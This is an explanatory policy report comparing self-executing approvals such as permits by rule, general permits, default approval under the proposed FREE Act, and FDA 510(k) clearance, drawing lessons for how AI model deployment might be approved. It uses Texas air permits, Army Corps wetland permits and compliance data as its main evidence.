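# Self-executing approval for AI deployment and the compliance record of similar programs

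## What a self-executing approval is and how to judge one

A self-executing approval is a permission that takes effect once a party meets conditions fixed in advance, without a government agency deciding the individual case. The usual alternative is sign-off, where an agency must approve each case before the activity may start. Suppose a company has trained an AI model and wants to sell access to it. Under a sign-off rule, the company sends its test results to an agency and waits for an official to say yes, which may take weeks or years. Under a self-executing rule, it runs the tests and installs the safeguards on a published list, and can launch the day it finishes. Both rules could require the same tests, but under the self-executing rule nobody has to agree with the company before the product reaches the public.

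Legislators drafting AI bills now face this choice, and most of the experience they can draw on comes from regulating other things, such as wetlands, medical devices and chemicals.

### Four designs, from least agency control to most

The lightest design is a permit by rule without notice. A permit by rule is a regulation that authorizes any activity meeting its written conditions, and if it requires no notice, people can use it without telling the agency. A general permit, which an agency issues once for a whole category of activity, can work the same way. *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, by the law professors Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which lets anyone fill a wetland under certain circumstances without filing any paperwork. Nobody has to wait for approval, but the public is exposed to breaches that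 can continue until somebody happens to notice them. To act, the agency must first discover the activity and then prove that it fell outside the conditions.

In self-certification with notice, the company sends the agency a signed statement that it meets the requirements, then starts work. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) describes a version called a notice of intent, which lets the sender go ahead unless the agency moves to halt the activity. The company still loses no time. The agency still has to prove a breach, but it now knows who is operating and has an address to visit and a signed statement to compare with what it finds there.

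A default approval takes effect if the agency does not object before a review period ends. The *Full Responsibility and Expedited Enforcement Act* (FREE Act), a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, proposes this kind of approval. Each agency would write standards for the permits it considered suitable, and an applicant would only have to certify that it meets them all. If the agency made no decision within 180 days, the permit would be treated as granted. The bill calls this "permitting by rule", but the review period makes it a default approval. The agency could refuse a permit only by naming a standard the applicant had not met, and only after giving the applicant a reasonable chance to fix the problem. It could later audit, suspend or revoke the permit, but it would bear the burden of proof in a court appeal.

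The U.S. House of Representatives' *Full Responsibility and Expedited Enforcement Act* (2025) came out of committee on October 28, 2025. The *Full Responsibility and Expedited Enforcement (FREE) Act Legislative Summary* from Rep. Maloy's office, which covers an earlier version with a 30-day clock, presents shifting the burden of proof from the applicant to the government as part of the design. Under any such clock, the applicant bears the burden of delay until the deadline, after which the public bears the risk because applications that an overworked agency hasn't decided are approved automatically.

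Under sign-off, an applicant cannot proceed until it persuades the agency to approve. Each month of waiting hurts the applicant and the customers who would have gained from the product. Once approved, the applicant has some protection, because it can point to the permission when someone complains. US water law has a "permit shield", which protects a permit holder from suit over pollution that the agency reasonably contemplated when it issued the permit. Manupipatpong (2016), in *ICG Hazard*, discusses the first appeals court case on how the shield applies to general permits, and argues that extending it to them would harm the waters the law exists to protect. An agency writes a general permit without reviewing each site, so the holder would get the legal protection of a site review that nobody carried out.

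### When a general permit makes sense

Biber and Ruhl offer the fullest theory of this choice. They define a permit as permission that an agency grants, at its discretion, to do something the law otherwise forbids. A statute must authorize the permission, and a court can review it. Permits therefore fall between exemption, where no one needs permission, and prohibition, where no one can get it. They range from general permits, under which an activity is lawful unless the agency withdraws its approval, to specific permits, or sign-offs, under which the activity is unlawful unless the agency approves it.

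With a general permit, the agency does most of its work before anyone applies. Officials must establish that the whole category of activity is unlikely to do significant harm, take public comment and face any lawsuits. After that, each user adds almost no work. Specific permits take little work to set up, but the agency must then gather facts, negotiate and possibly litigate for every application.

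Biber and Ruhl base the initial choice between general and specific permits on the risk of harm and how much that risk varies from one instance to the next. They favor general permits where both are low, specific permits where both are high, and something in between in mixed cases. They reason that tailoring terms to one applicant takes a lot of work and gains little if each instance can do only slight damage, or if all instances do much the same damage whatever the terms. The typical candidate for a general permit is an activity in which a great many similar actors each do a small harm that adds up. Their example is greenhouse gas emissions, for which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once estimated that six million sources might need permits under the Clean Air Act.

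They then list seven considerations that can favor general permits even where harm and variance weigh against them. These include heavy entry costs for small firms, no substantial need for new information about each instance, and political resistance strong enough to prevent any regulation at all. They warn against relying on a single consideration, especially the political one. That warning matters for any industry with good lobbyists, since an agency can use a general permit to lower the real standard while appearing to keep it.

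The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which recommends procedures to federal agencies, turned much of this into two lists of eight factors in its 2015 recommendation, *Designing Federal Permitting Programs*. Biber and Ruhl were consultants on the project. One factor favoring general permits is that the agency does not need to monitor the activity closely. This fits poorly with a common proposal for risky products, which is to approve them quickly and watch them carefully afterwards. ACUS would treat that approach as a hybrid. Its example is a set of Corps wetland permits that cover a whole category of work but require detailed notice and sometimes direct authorization before building starts.

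However, as an agency adds conditions to a hybrid and checks each use against them, a court may decide that the agency is making individual decisions and owes hearings and review to the public. Biber and Ruhl admit that nobody can say exactly when that happens.

### Epstein's complaint, and the replies

Biber and Ruhl were answering Richard Epstein, a law professor who attacked permitting as a whole in 1995. He objected to the power to forbid an activity by statute and then let officials allow it on terms they choose. He called this a "complete inversion" of the proper distribution of power in a legal system and a "racket".

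Epstein restated the case in Ricochet's *The Environmental Permit Menace*, a 2016 attack on US environmental review. He argues that any permit system can make two kinds of error: it can approve a harmful project, or it can block or delay a good one. Regulators, he says, attend to the first and hardly count the second. Epstein would have the law step in only when pollution or a similar harm has happened or is about to. The developer would pay for any damage, however careful it had been, and a court could halt the work until the developer fixed the fault. Having a permit would not be a defense. His main example is the repair of the Santa Monica freeway after the 1994 Northridge earthquake. The governor waived environmental safeguards and offered the contractor $200,000 for each day saved, and the road reopened 74 days early. But the bonus may explain much of that speed, and replacing bridges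 on an existing route is very familiar work.

Epstein's remedy goes further than a self-executing approval because it drops the list of conditions as well as the wait. It works only if money can repair the harm and the defendant has enough to pay for it. Johnston, who broadly sides with Epstein, says regulators usually justify permits by arguing that they must act beforehand where damage would be irreversible or beyond compensation. He objects that practice has drifted from this justification, since wetland regulators typically let a landowner build if the landowner pays a private firm to preserve land elsewhere.

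In *The Permit Power Revisited* (2014), the long original of their 2016 article, Biber and Ruhl agree with Epstein that the permit power is vast, ripe for abuse, and ignored by scholars. They call most of the rest of his argument an incomplete caricature, because he wrote as if every permit were a specific one. A general permit leaves an official little to bargain with, since an applicant who meets the conditions needs no favor. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, found their argument stronger than Epstein's but disliked their view that burdensome applications have some value because they screen out activities that bring their owners little benefit. The reviewer would rather charge a tax tied to the harm, because paperwork wastes money that a tax would transfer.

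Environmental lawyers Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016) criticize Biber and Ruhl from the opposite side in *General Permits*. They accept the theory but distrust the agency. General permits save the Corps staff time and political trouble, and environmental groups cannot afford to challenge all 52 of its nationwide permits, so the Corps has a strong incentive to use them too broadly. The statute limits these permits to similar activities with "minimal" adverse effects but doesn't define "minimal." Under the permit for sea walls and similar structures, a Corps engineer can waive the limit on fill by finding in writing that the effects will be minimal. Sapp and Lipscomb worked for the organization then suing over that permit, and their account reads like a legal brief, but the incentive they describe is real.

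Biber's *Of Pipelines, Protests, and General Permits* (Legal Planet, 2016) gives the example of the Dakota Access oil pipeline, hundreds of miles long, which the Corps approved under a general permit for utility projects. The Corps had jurisdiction only over the short stretches that touched water, so it treated the project as small and did no environmental review specific to it. Each crossing may well have met the permit's conditions, but the category of projects it covered was too wide.

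### Two toy calculations

Two small models, with invented numbers and meant only as illustrations, help to locate the disagreement. Start with a firm that weighs nothing but money. It complies when

p × F > C,

where p is the chance that the agency catches a breach, F is the penalty and C is the cost of complying. With a cost of $2 million and a penalty of $10 million, the chance of being caught must exceed 20%. If the agency catches only one breach in twenty, the penalty has to exceed $40 million to have the same effect.

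Benn and Fewell (2016), in *Comment on The Permit Power Revisited*, provide a real counterpart. Both are former EPA water officials who went into private practice, and they largely favor general permits. They concede that general permit holders are more likely to escape enforcement than individual permit holders because there are many more of them, though both face the same civil and criminal penalties. In the model, that means a lower p with an unchanged F, so some firms that would comply under an individual permit will not under a general one. As evidence that enforcement still has consequences, Benn and Fewell cite a $4.3 million case in 2008 against four of the largest US home builders. That is about $1.1 million each if split evenly, and whether it deters anyone depends on how much a builder saves by skipping the controls across all its sites.

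Fines are only part of F. An agency with stop power, the legal authority to halt or withdraw an activity that has already begun, can also threaten a company's revenue. For a successful product, the lost revenue may be much larger than any fine.

The other model compares sign-off with checking later. Sign-off is worth its delay when

v × H × (q − r) > D.

Here v is the share of products that are bad, H is the harm each bad one would do, q is the share of that harm that review before launch prevents, r is the share that later checks prevent, and D is the cost of delay per product, good or bad. Suppose v is 2%, q is 0.6, r is 0.2 and D is $1 million. If a bad product does $50 million of harm, review before launch prevents an extra $0.4 million of harm per product on average, which is less than the $1 million cost of delay. If a bad product does $5 billion of harm, review prevents an extra $40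 million per product, which far exceeds that cost. The break-even harm is $125 million per bad product.

Much of the argument between Epstein and his critics can be expressed in terms of this inequality. He thinks D is large and that officials ignore it. Those who stress irreversible harm are claiming that r is close to zero, because a later check cannot undo the damage. If r is zero, the break-even harm falls to about $83 million. Biber and Ruhl's point about variance is about q. When instances are much alike, a reviewer learns little from the next file, and review prevents little that a well-written rule would have missed.

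The weak point is v, because it can change with the approval rule. Firms may send out worse products if they know nobody will check them before launch. Suppose that v stays at 2% under sign-off but rises without it, and keep the harm at $50 million, the case in which sign-off did worse. Expected harm per product is then $50 million × v × 0.8 under later checks, against $0.4 million under sign-off. The two rules break even when v reaches 3.5%. A modest fall in care is therefore enough to make sign-off the better rule, and an agency cannot estimate the size of that fall from the record of a program that has always required sign-off. Sign-off could also raise v, if makers grow careless because they expect the reviewer to catch their mistakes.

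### Three traps in compliance data

Real programs could in principle supply some of these quantities. They most often produce a compliance rate, which is the share of checked parties that met the conditions. This rate is misleading in at least three ways.

The number of violations found depends on the number of inspections made. Suppose one in ten permit holders breaks the rules in each of two states. The state that makes 1,000 inspections will find about 100 violations, while the state that makes 50 will find about five and look twenty times cleaner. Dividing violations by inspections helps only if inspectors choose sites at random. If they follow up complaints, the rate will overstate violations, and if they announce their visits, it will probably understate them. Where a permit requires no notice, inspectors have no list to sample from because, as Biber and Ruhl point out, the agency has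 no information about who is carrying on the activity. Even with a list, the number of permit holders is a problem. According to Benn and Fewell, the federal water discharge program has roughly 46,700 individual permits, while some 684,500 parties operate under about 775 general permits.

Comparing harm under lighter and stricter approval routes can also mislead. Regulators send safer cases down the lighter route, so it will show less harm even if it prevents none. Benn and Fewell note that general water permits cover discharges that do significantly less damage than those under individual permits. Comparing accident rates between the two would mostly measure how regulators sorted the discharges. The same caution applies to 510(k) clearance, the US Food and Drug Administration's finding that a new medical device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully sold. A fairer test compares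 similar cases on either side of a cutoff, or the same activity before and after a rule change.

A count of violations can also mix paperwork breaches with actual harm, since a late report and a poisoned stream can each count as one violation. Benn and Fewell relay the complaint that enforcement of individual water permits has focused on small breaches of permit limits, and that some cities have had to spend billions of dollars on sewage tunnels with, in some cases, no meaningful gain for the environment or public health. A company can also meet every written condition and still do damage that the drafters didn't foresee. Many US waters still fell short of state quality standards in 2016, after more than four decades of federal discharge permits, in large part because the pollution had shifted from single pipes to scattered sources.

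## Environmental permits by rule and general permits

Environmental agencies adopted self-executing approvals largely because they regulate far more boilers, culverts and paint booths than their staff can review. Texas, for example, lets many small sources of air pollution start up without telling the state. The US Army Corps of Engineers does the same for tens of thousands of wetland projects a year. Virginia uses the phrase "permit by rule" for solar and wind farms, but its officials still review each project. The sponsors of the federal FREE Act want to extend permit by rule across the whole government, and advocates of faster permitting cite state results as evidence, so it matters what those results measured.

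### Texas air permits by rule

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) has written separate permits by rule for dozens of activities. TCEQ's *Numerical Index to Air Permits by Rule* describes them as covering activities that emit more than a trivial amount but too little to need another kind of permit. The operator's duties vary widely from one permit by rule to another.

| What the operator must do | Examples |
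|---|---|
| Nothing, not even keep records | Space heating, restaurant kitchens, barbecue pits, fuel pumps |
| Keep records | Slaughterhouses, sand and gravel works, chlorine repackaging |
| Notify TCEQ within 10 days | Replacement of an existing facility |
| Submit a claim before building | Auto body shops, aerospace plants, uranium recovery |
| Wait for approval before building | Asphalt silos, bulk mineral handling, caged-hen egg farms |

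The bottom row is in effect a sign-off requirement. The rows also don't follow any obvious order of danger, since a plant that repackages chlorine, a poisonous gas, only has to keep records, while an asphalt silo needs approval.

General limits apply on top of the conditions for each activity. The Texas Administrative Code's *Requirements for Permitting by Rule* caps each facility at 250 tons a year of carbon monoxide or nitrogen oxides. The cap is 25 tons for sulfur dioxide and for volatile organic compounds, the vapors from fuels and solvents that help to form smog. Fine dust has lower caps of 15 or 10 tons, depending on particle size. Greenhouse gases do not count toward the caps. A new source large enough to be "major" under federal law, or a major change to an existing one, must get an individual permit.

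A facility in this sense can be as small as one tank or engine, and a site may hold many of them, so Texas applies the same caps to the combined emissions of everything permitted by rule at a site. But the combined caps no longer apply once any facility at the site has gone through public notice and comment for an individual permit. A chemical plant that took one unit through that process years ago could add four more over time, each emitting 20 tons of vapors a year. Each would meet the general limit, though together they would emit 80 tons. The plant might still fall under the federal rules on major changes, and Texas forbids operators to evade individual permits by "artificial limitations", but someone at the agency would have to add up the units' emissions to notice.

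### A gas site, from conditions to operation

A company that wants to install a separator, some storage tanks and a flare at a new gas well in West Texas would look first at the permit by rule for oil and gas sites. TCEQ's *Oil and Gas Handling and Production Facilities* sets out the 2012 version of that permit.

The company first tests the gas for hydrogen sulfide, which is toxic. Gas with less than 24 parts per million is called "sweet". The company then estimates the site's annual emissions, including the gas that bubbles out of oil as the pressure drops. If the totals are under 25 tons for vapors and sulfur compounds and 250 tons for nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide, and the flare and any engines meet separate rules, the company can start operating. *Oil and Gas* (Ni, 2022), a training presentation by a TCEQ specialist, confirms that a sweet site needs neither notification nor registration,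 although an engine above 240 horsepower must be registered.

Sites handling gas above 24 parts per million, which is called "sour", must meet much more specific conditions. The site must be at least a quarter of a mile from any home or recreational area that the site's owner does not control. Its vents may release a combined maximum of 4 pounds of sulfur compounds an hour, and their required height increases from 20 to 68 feet with the release rate. The company must register before operating and send documents showing that it will meet every requirement. TCEQ reviews registrations within 45 days, or authorizes them the same day through its online system. A site that cannot meet the conditions needs an individual permit.

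The vent height requirement is easy to check, because two engineers with a tape measure would agree on whether a vent is 20 feet high. The tonnage limits are harder to check because they depend on estimates, and TCEQ's guidance lets operators assume that a flare destroys 98% of the vapors sent to it. A site that sends 1,000 tons of vapors a year to its flare would therefore report 20 tons of emissions, which is within the 25-ton limit. If the flare went out for two days, more than five extra tons would escape and the site would exceed the limit, but an estimate that still assumed 98% destruction would not show it.

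Texas has a stricter version for the Barnett Shale, a gas field that extends under Dallas and Fort Worth. Operators there must notify TCEQ before construction, register within 90 or 180 days of starting up, and carry out monitoring. The rule originally covered 23 counties. According to TCEQ's *Air PBR 106.352*, the commission removed eight of them in 2012, and those counties went back to the version without notification. The commission also gave existing sites in the remaining counties two more years, until January 2015, to report their existence.

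### What is known about compliance in Texas

TCEQ has no registrations from most sweet-gas sites outside the Barnett Shale, so it has no ready list for drawing a random sample. An inspector could find the wells, because another state agency licenses the drilling, but would have to ask each operator for the estimates that justify operating without a permit. The evidence on compliance comes from people who were looking for violations and from disputes about large plants.

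One such dispute concerned the lignite-burning Oak Grove power station. Large sources like it need a federal operating permit that gathers all their air pollution requirements in one document, and environmental groups petitioned against Oak Grove's. EPA (2021) upheld two of their complaints about permits by rule. Texas lets operators certify legally binding emission limits lower than a permit by rule's general limits, which they often do to stay out of stricter federal programs. Oak Grove's operating permit did not refer to the registrations that contained its certified limits.

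The other complaint was about proof of compliance. The permit required Oak Grove to keep records showing that it complied, but let it choose the method, such as production figures, engineering calculations, maintenance logs or direct measurement. One of the rules it relied on, for tanks and a loading facility, listed the chemicals it could store but required no monitoring. EPA concluded that neither the agency nor the public could tell which method Oak Grove was using, or whether the method was good enough. EPA did not find that the plant polluted too much, but an outsider could not have determined from the permit whether it did.

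EPA took more than four years to answer the petition. By then TCEQ had begun requiring applications for operating permits to include a supplementary table listing each registration and, for some rules, the monitoring. The law firm Mitchell Williams describes a case in which EPA rejected objections to how Texas used this table at an olefins plant in Harris County, so the table seems to have satisfied EPA there. It does little for a small well site, which normally has no federal operating permit to attach it to.

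The best-known figures for the oil fields come from the campaign group Earthworks. DeSmog's *Texas Regulators Failing to Act on Pollution Complaints in Permian Oilfields* (2020) reports that Earthworks members visited 298 wells, compressor stations and processing plants over five years and filed 141 complaints with TCEQ. The commission took action to reduce pollution, such as citing the company, in 17 cases (12%). These figures can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because Earthworks chose which sites to visit and a visible plume may be legal. They are more useful as evidence about enforcement, since the state seldom acted even when someone else had done the detecting.

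EPA has searched the same region, the Permian Basin, from helicopters with infrared cameras. It reports 48 enforcement orders over five years, with penalties totaling $4.9 million, or about $102,000 per order. Based on the penalty alone, a company that put its chance of being caught at 10% would find it worth spending only about $10,000 to comply. The orders also require repairs and often better monitoring, which raises the cost of being caught. But 48 orders in five years is few for a region with so many wells.

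A dispute over flaring in Texas shows why outside observers have trouble counting violations. Earthworks reported that between 69% and 84% of the flares it studied had no permit from the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas drilling in the state. The commission replied that a flare seen briefly from the air, with no permit on file, is not necessarily illegal, because its rules allow some flaring without one. Those permits are separate from TCEQ's air rules, but wherever the law allows an activity without notice, an observer cannot tell from missing paperwork whether an operator is breaking the law.

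TCEQ is generally lenient about unplanned pollution. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Report Documents Systemic Failure of Texas to Correct Repeat Offenders* covers releases from accidents, startups and maintenance up to August 2022. The state made the company analyze the cause and act to prevent a repeat in only 0.5% of these cases. The figures include sites with individual permits, so they do not show that permits by rule are worse, but they suggest that the state is poorly placed to make up for light initial checks by checking more heavily later.

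### Small sources that add up

Texas law makes it hard to treat neighboring gas sites as one. As Ni explains, TCEQ can combine them only if they are under common control, within a quarter mile of each other, dependent on each other to operate, and in the same industrial group. Ten sweet-gas sites spaced half a mile apart, each emitting 24 tons of vapors a year, would put 240 tons a year into the local air. None would have to register because of these emissions, even if one company owned them all.

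Operators also divide sites on purpose. *'Major' Problem in Texas*, an Inside Climate News investigation, describes ten cases in which TCEQ allegedly treated major polluters as minor ones. In one, a tank terminal near Houston got a permit for 24.9 tons of vapors a year when the federal threshold was 25, and then another for 24.9. After EPA raised the threshold to 100 tons, the terminal got a third permit, for 97.2. Its authorized total reached 147 tons without the review that major sources face.

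These were individual permits, and a TCEQ engineer had read the applications. He warned in 2014 that the company seemed to be circumventing federal review, and his agency pushed back for months before it gave way. In another of the ten cases, a West Texas plant that boosts gas pressure and flares gas in emergencies was permitted to emit 0.01 tons of sulfur dioxide a year but released more than 250 tons a year from 2017 to 2020. Companies have every reason to try to stay under a threshold, and requiring sign-off doesn't solve that problem if the agency lacks the will to enforce it. But the review did leave a record in the engineer's memo. Under a rule that required no notice, nobody at the agency would have known about the second set of tanks in advance, and reporters would have had no file to find.

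### Virginia's checklist for solar farms

Virginia's permit by rule for small renewable energy projects requires much more from developers than the no-notice rules in Texas do. A developer must submit, among other things, the local government's certification that the project complies with its land-use rules, an engineer's certification of the design, and an analysis of the effects on wildlife and historic sites. If those effects are serious, the developer must add a plan to offset them. It must also invite public comment. It cannot start construction until the state's Department of Environmental Quality has checked the submission and responded.

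In Virginia's program for power plants, the state reviews each developer's file against a fixed checklist before signing off. This helps developers a good deal, because officials cannot add requirements partway through and a company can tell beforehand roughly what will satisfy them. But a developer cannot start just by certifying its own compliance, so the program does not prove that self-executing approval works for power plants.

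The most obvious physical risk at a solar farm comes during construction, when contractors clear and grade large areas and rain can carry the loose soil into streams until plants grow back. The permit by rule leaves most of this risk to separate erosion and stormwater approvals. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Laboratories of Bureaucracy*, a survey of state reforms by a free-market think tank, notes that Virginia approves erosion and stormwater plans faster when licensed engineers submit them. That may well be reasonable, since engineers can lose their licenses for bad work. But approving a plan doesn't ensure that a silt fence will hold in a storm, and only site visits can establish whether it did.

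The institute also praises the state's public tracking system, launched in late 2022. Anyone can look up a pending permit and see what step it has reached, who is responsible for the next step, and how the time taken compares with the target. A similar public record of what inspectors found after construction began would show whether projects complied with their permits.

### Wetland permits from the Army Corps of Engineers

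Federal law requires a permit to put soil, rock or other fill into protected wetlands and streams. The Army Corps of Engineers covers most of this work with nationwide permits, each for one category of activity, such as roads, power lines or solar and wind projects on land. Many of these permits limit the loss of wetland to half an acre, and several of the most common ones require the builder to notify the Corps if the loss exceeds a tenth of an acre. Private builders must also notify the Corps, whatever the size of the loss, if the project may affect a protected species nearby. The builder can usually go ahead if the Corps doesn't reply within 45 days of receiving a complete notice, but not while a question about protected species remains open.

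One permit can therefore contain three of the designs described earlier. A road crossing that fills a twentieth of an acre may proceed without notifying the Corps, one that fills a quarter of an acre gets default approval, and one that fills a whole acre needs sign-off. The requirements increase with the area filled, which is easy to measure and a fair but imperfect guide to harm. Filling a tenth of an acre of rare bog may do more harm than filling an acre of wet pasture.

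*Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward* (Adelman, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Army Corps of Engineers authorized an average of 63,000 activities a year from 2012 to 2015, about 50,000 of them under nationwide permits. Some 31,000 of those required no application or prior approval, so roughly half of all authorized activities went ahead on the builder's own judgment. The Corps now issues only about 1,900 standard permits a year, which involve full individual review.

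General permits are faster than standard permits. In 2016, nationwide permits that needed Corps approval took 40 days on average, compared with 217 days for standard permits. The 217-day figure understates the wait because it excludes the time before the Corps published notice of the application. Lawyers who handle these cases told Adelman and colleagues that the whole process probably takes two to three years. The 40-day figure overstates the average wait under nationwide permits because it excludes thousands of projects that did not wait at all.

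The 177-day difference between the two averages reflects both the type of permit and the projects themselves. Standard permits go to the larger and more contested projects, which would take longer under any system. The averages therefore cannot show how much time a general permit saves a given project.

The record on what happened afterwards is much weaker. Builders who destroy wetlands often have to create or restore others in exchange. When the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed Corps files in 2005, it found no evidence that most of the permit holders required to send monitoring reports on this replacement work had ever sent one. Inspections were even rarer. Some builders surely did the work without reporting it, but the Corps could not tell which ones, even though it had allowed the wetlands to be destroyed partly because builders promised to replace them.

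Sapp and colleagues' criticism that the Corps overuses general permits is about an earlier stage, when the Corps draws the permit categories. The Corps can answer that if it had to process the 50,000 activities now under nationwide permits as standard permits, its standard caseload of about 1,900 would grow more than twenty-five times. Congress is unlikely to pay for that, and most of the applications would be for culverts and boat ramps.

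The answer is persuasive for small projects but much less so for large ones. Regulators could exclude a pipeline like Dakota Access from the general permit without reviewing every culvert individually. As with the gas sites in Texas, the problem comes from measuring each piece separately. A limit on the whole project would solve it with little added burden, because few projects are of that kind.

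### The FREE Act's version

The FREE Act would make every federal agency consider permit by rule. Under the House bill, each agency would have 240 days to report to Congress on every type of permit it issues and decide whether permit by rule could replace the current system in whole or in part. It would have to explain why it excluded any permit type and what change in law or practice would remove the obstacle. An agency that missed the deadline could have to pay the legal fees of applicants who successfully sued over delay. After reporting, each agency would have 12 months to write the new rules.

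The application would need to contain only the applicant's certification, and supporting documents would be optional. The agency would have seven days to point out a missing certification. It could audit the application before the 180-day period ended and the permit holder later, and could make "reasonable" requests for documents. If it found a permit holder in breach, it could demand corrections instead of suspending or revoking the permit.

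The bill's sponsors argue in its findings that agencies have wide discretion and that their deadlines are either missing or ignored, so officials can stall projects or discourage them altogether. They also argue that staff would do more good by pursuing violators than by reviewing applications. This second argument is good in principle, because reviewing harmless applications takes time that officials could spend on inspections.

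The hours might not move, because the bill permits audits but does not require or fund them. An agency that lost an appeal would have to pay the other side's legal fees from its own budget unless it could show that its action had been substantially justified. The agency would also carry the burden of proof, so a cautious manager might well leave doubtful cases alone. The Corps had the legal authority to pursue missing reports on replacement wetlands, and TCEQ had many complaints it could have investigated, but both agencies underused their authority to check.

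The 180-day deadline would also do less than its supporters might expect. It is longer than both the 45 days Texas allows for reviewing a registration and the 40-day average for nationwide permits in 2016, so a federal agency that adopted it for small, routine activities could slow their approval. It would matter more for large projects that now wait years, but the theory of general permits offers the least support for these because they do more harm and vary more from case to case. The bill contains no test of how much harm an activity does or how much it varies. It does require agencies to list the interests each permit protects, which could be a start.

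The Competitive Enterprise Institute offers plenty of evidence that states can issue permits faster. Iowa cut the time for some air permits from 62 days to six and cleared a backlog of 600 applications. A team reviewed the state's procedures and reduced the steps from 23 to seven and the handoffs from 18 to four. On Maui, after the 2023 wildfires, a private firm hired by the county cut average approval times from about 200 days to 73. Pennsylvania and Michigan refund fees when they miss a deadline, and Michigan law approves certain permits automatically if the agency fails to act in time.

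Most of these reforms kept official sign-off. Iowa's officials, for example, still decide on each application but do so sooner. If anything, this weakens the case for the FREE Act, because it suggests that an agency can remove much of the delay without giving up the review. Such reforms do not always shorten reviews, however. Washington State publishes its processing times every year, but its average review has apparently grown longer, perhaps because applications increased.

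The institute says its main purpose is to document what states have done, and it leaves others to judge which reforms suit them. Its figures cover days, backlogs and steps. They don't measure whether the air or water near the faster projects got worse, or whether permit holders kept their promises. Its one warning about quality comes from audits in Honolulu, which found problems with the work of private reviewers the city had let into its building permit process.

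Adelman and colleagues also dispute the diagnosis. They blame most of the delay that agencies cause on tight budgets, missing expertise and inconsistent local offices. They cite a survey in which wind and solar developers attributed fewer than 15% of their delayed or canceled projects to environmental regulation. Developers of copper mines might have answered differently, and two of the four authors used to defend federal permits in court for the Justice Department. Still, if agencies are short of staff, approving permits by default would let some take effect without review.

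They also cite a 2017 study by Mark Capone and John Ruple, one of the few to examine actual environmental outcomes. It compared oil and gas wells that federal officials had approved under a shortcut created by Congress with wells that had gone through fuller environmental analysis. The shortcut wells did significantly more environmental damage, partly because officials approved them piece by piece and the companies laid out roads and drilling pads inefficiently. This result is harder to dismiss because regulators usually send the safer cases through the lighter route. But the study covers only one industry and a shortcut in environmental review, so it is not conclusive evidence of how a permit by rule would perform elsewhere.

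Agencies could fix some of the FREE Act's weaknesses themselves. The bill's definition of the standards an applicant must certify is broad enough to include actions and measurements. An agency could therefore require a specific monitoring method, regular reports and a cap on the combined effect of related projects. A permit holder who failed to send the reports would be in breach of the permit. Texas let the operator of the Oak Grove plant choose how to prove compliance, and EPA could not determine whether the plant was complying.

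The provision for keeping an existing process alongside permit by rule would be harder to repair. An agency could keep both if it thought the existing process had value that permit by rule lacked, but each applicant would choose between them. A company with a strong application might pick either, but one that expected awkward questions would have good reason to certify under permit by rule and wait out the 180 days.

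## FDA 510(k) clearance of medical devices

A 510(k) clearance is not a self-executing approval, because a company with a new powered wheelchair, for example, must send FDA a submission and wait for a letter before selling it. But the law does set the test in advance. The company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully sold, called the predicate. The program's long record is therefore useful for judging preset conditions, even though an official applies them to each case. Device regulation also includes a true self-executing approval, since makers of many low-risk devices are exempt from 510(k) and can start selling without a decision from FDA.

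### Exempt devices

FDA puts each type of device in one of three classes. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, Class II moderate-risk ones such as powered wheelchairs, and Class III high-risk ones such as implanted pacemakers. According to FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, about 572 Class I types, or 74% of the class, are exempt from 510(k) clearance. Some Class II types are exempt too, and FDA adds to the list in batches. It exempted 336 Class II product codes (its labels for kinds of device) in July 2017 and another 14, for toxicology tests, in October 2026, according to its *Class I and Class II Device Exemptions*.

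The 510(k) exemption resembles a permit by rule with notice. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, an exempt maker still has to register with FDA, list its devices, label them properly and follow manufacturing quality rules, unless FDA has waived those as well. The exemption stops applying if the device has a different intended use from others of its type or works by a fundamentally different technology. Each maker decides for itself whether its device still qualifies. FDA Law Blog's *510(k) Exemption* suggests looking at what FDA has cleared since it granted the exemption, because if one device needed review, similar devices do too. FDA is better placed than the Texas air regulators because it at least has a list of companies and products.

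Exemption is the part of device regulation that is actually self-executing, but researchers have paid exempt devices little attention. One study of 113 very serious recalls found that eight (7%) involved exempt devices, but we can't calculate a recall rate from that without knowing how many exempt products were on sale. The larger recall studies start from FDA's records of clearances and approvals, which don't include exempt devices.

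The maker of a cleared device must submit a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but the maker itself decides whether a change meets that standard. FDA recommends that the maker document its reasons. For some changes, the maker can instead get FDA's agreement beforehand through a preauthorized change plan.

### How FDA decides that two devices are equivalent

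FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* describes how reviewers compare a new device with its predicate. The device fails if its intended use differs from the predicate's, or if differences in technology raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A device with the same intended use and the same technology passes. If the technology differs without raising such questions, the maker must supply data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

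If the new wheelchair has a lighter battery than the old one, the battery raises familiar questions, such as whether it overheats, which the maker can answer with laboratory tests. A wheelchair that a patient steers through a brain implant would raise questions that the old wheelchair never did, so it should fail. Many real cases fall between these two, and reviewers must judge what counts as a different question.

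A maker whose device fails 510(k) review can try again with new data or apply for full premarket approval (PMA), the route for most Class III devices. PMA requires the maker to show that the device itself is safe and effective, whereas a 510(k) only compares it with a predicate. If the device is lower-risk and has no suitable predicate, the maker can also use De Novo classification.

| | Exempt device | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
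|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker must show before sale | Nothing | Equivalence to a predicate | Safety and effectiveness |
| Usual evidence | None submitted | Laboratory tests, sometimes clinical data | Clinical trials |
| Review time | None | Usually within 90 days | 180 days allowed, often longer |
| Standard application fee, fiscal 2027 | None | $28,653 | $636,732 |
| Authorized in 2025 | No count | 3,238 | 41 |

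The fees come from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, and small businesses pay a quarter of the standard amounts. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, got the 2025 counts by searching FDA's databases. It also found 27 De Novo authorizations and 2,210 supplements, which are changes to devices that already had PMA. The 180-day figure for PMA reviews comes from *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*, and according to that paper the reviews generally take longer. FDA also reported that it missed its goal for the total time to a decision on 510(k) submissions from fiscal 2024.

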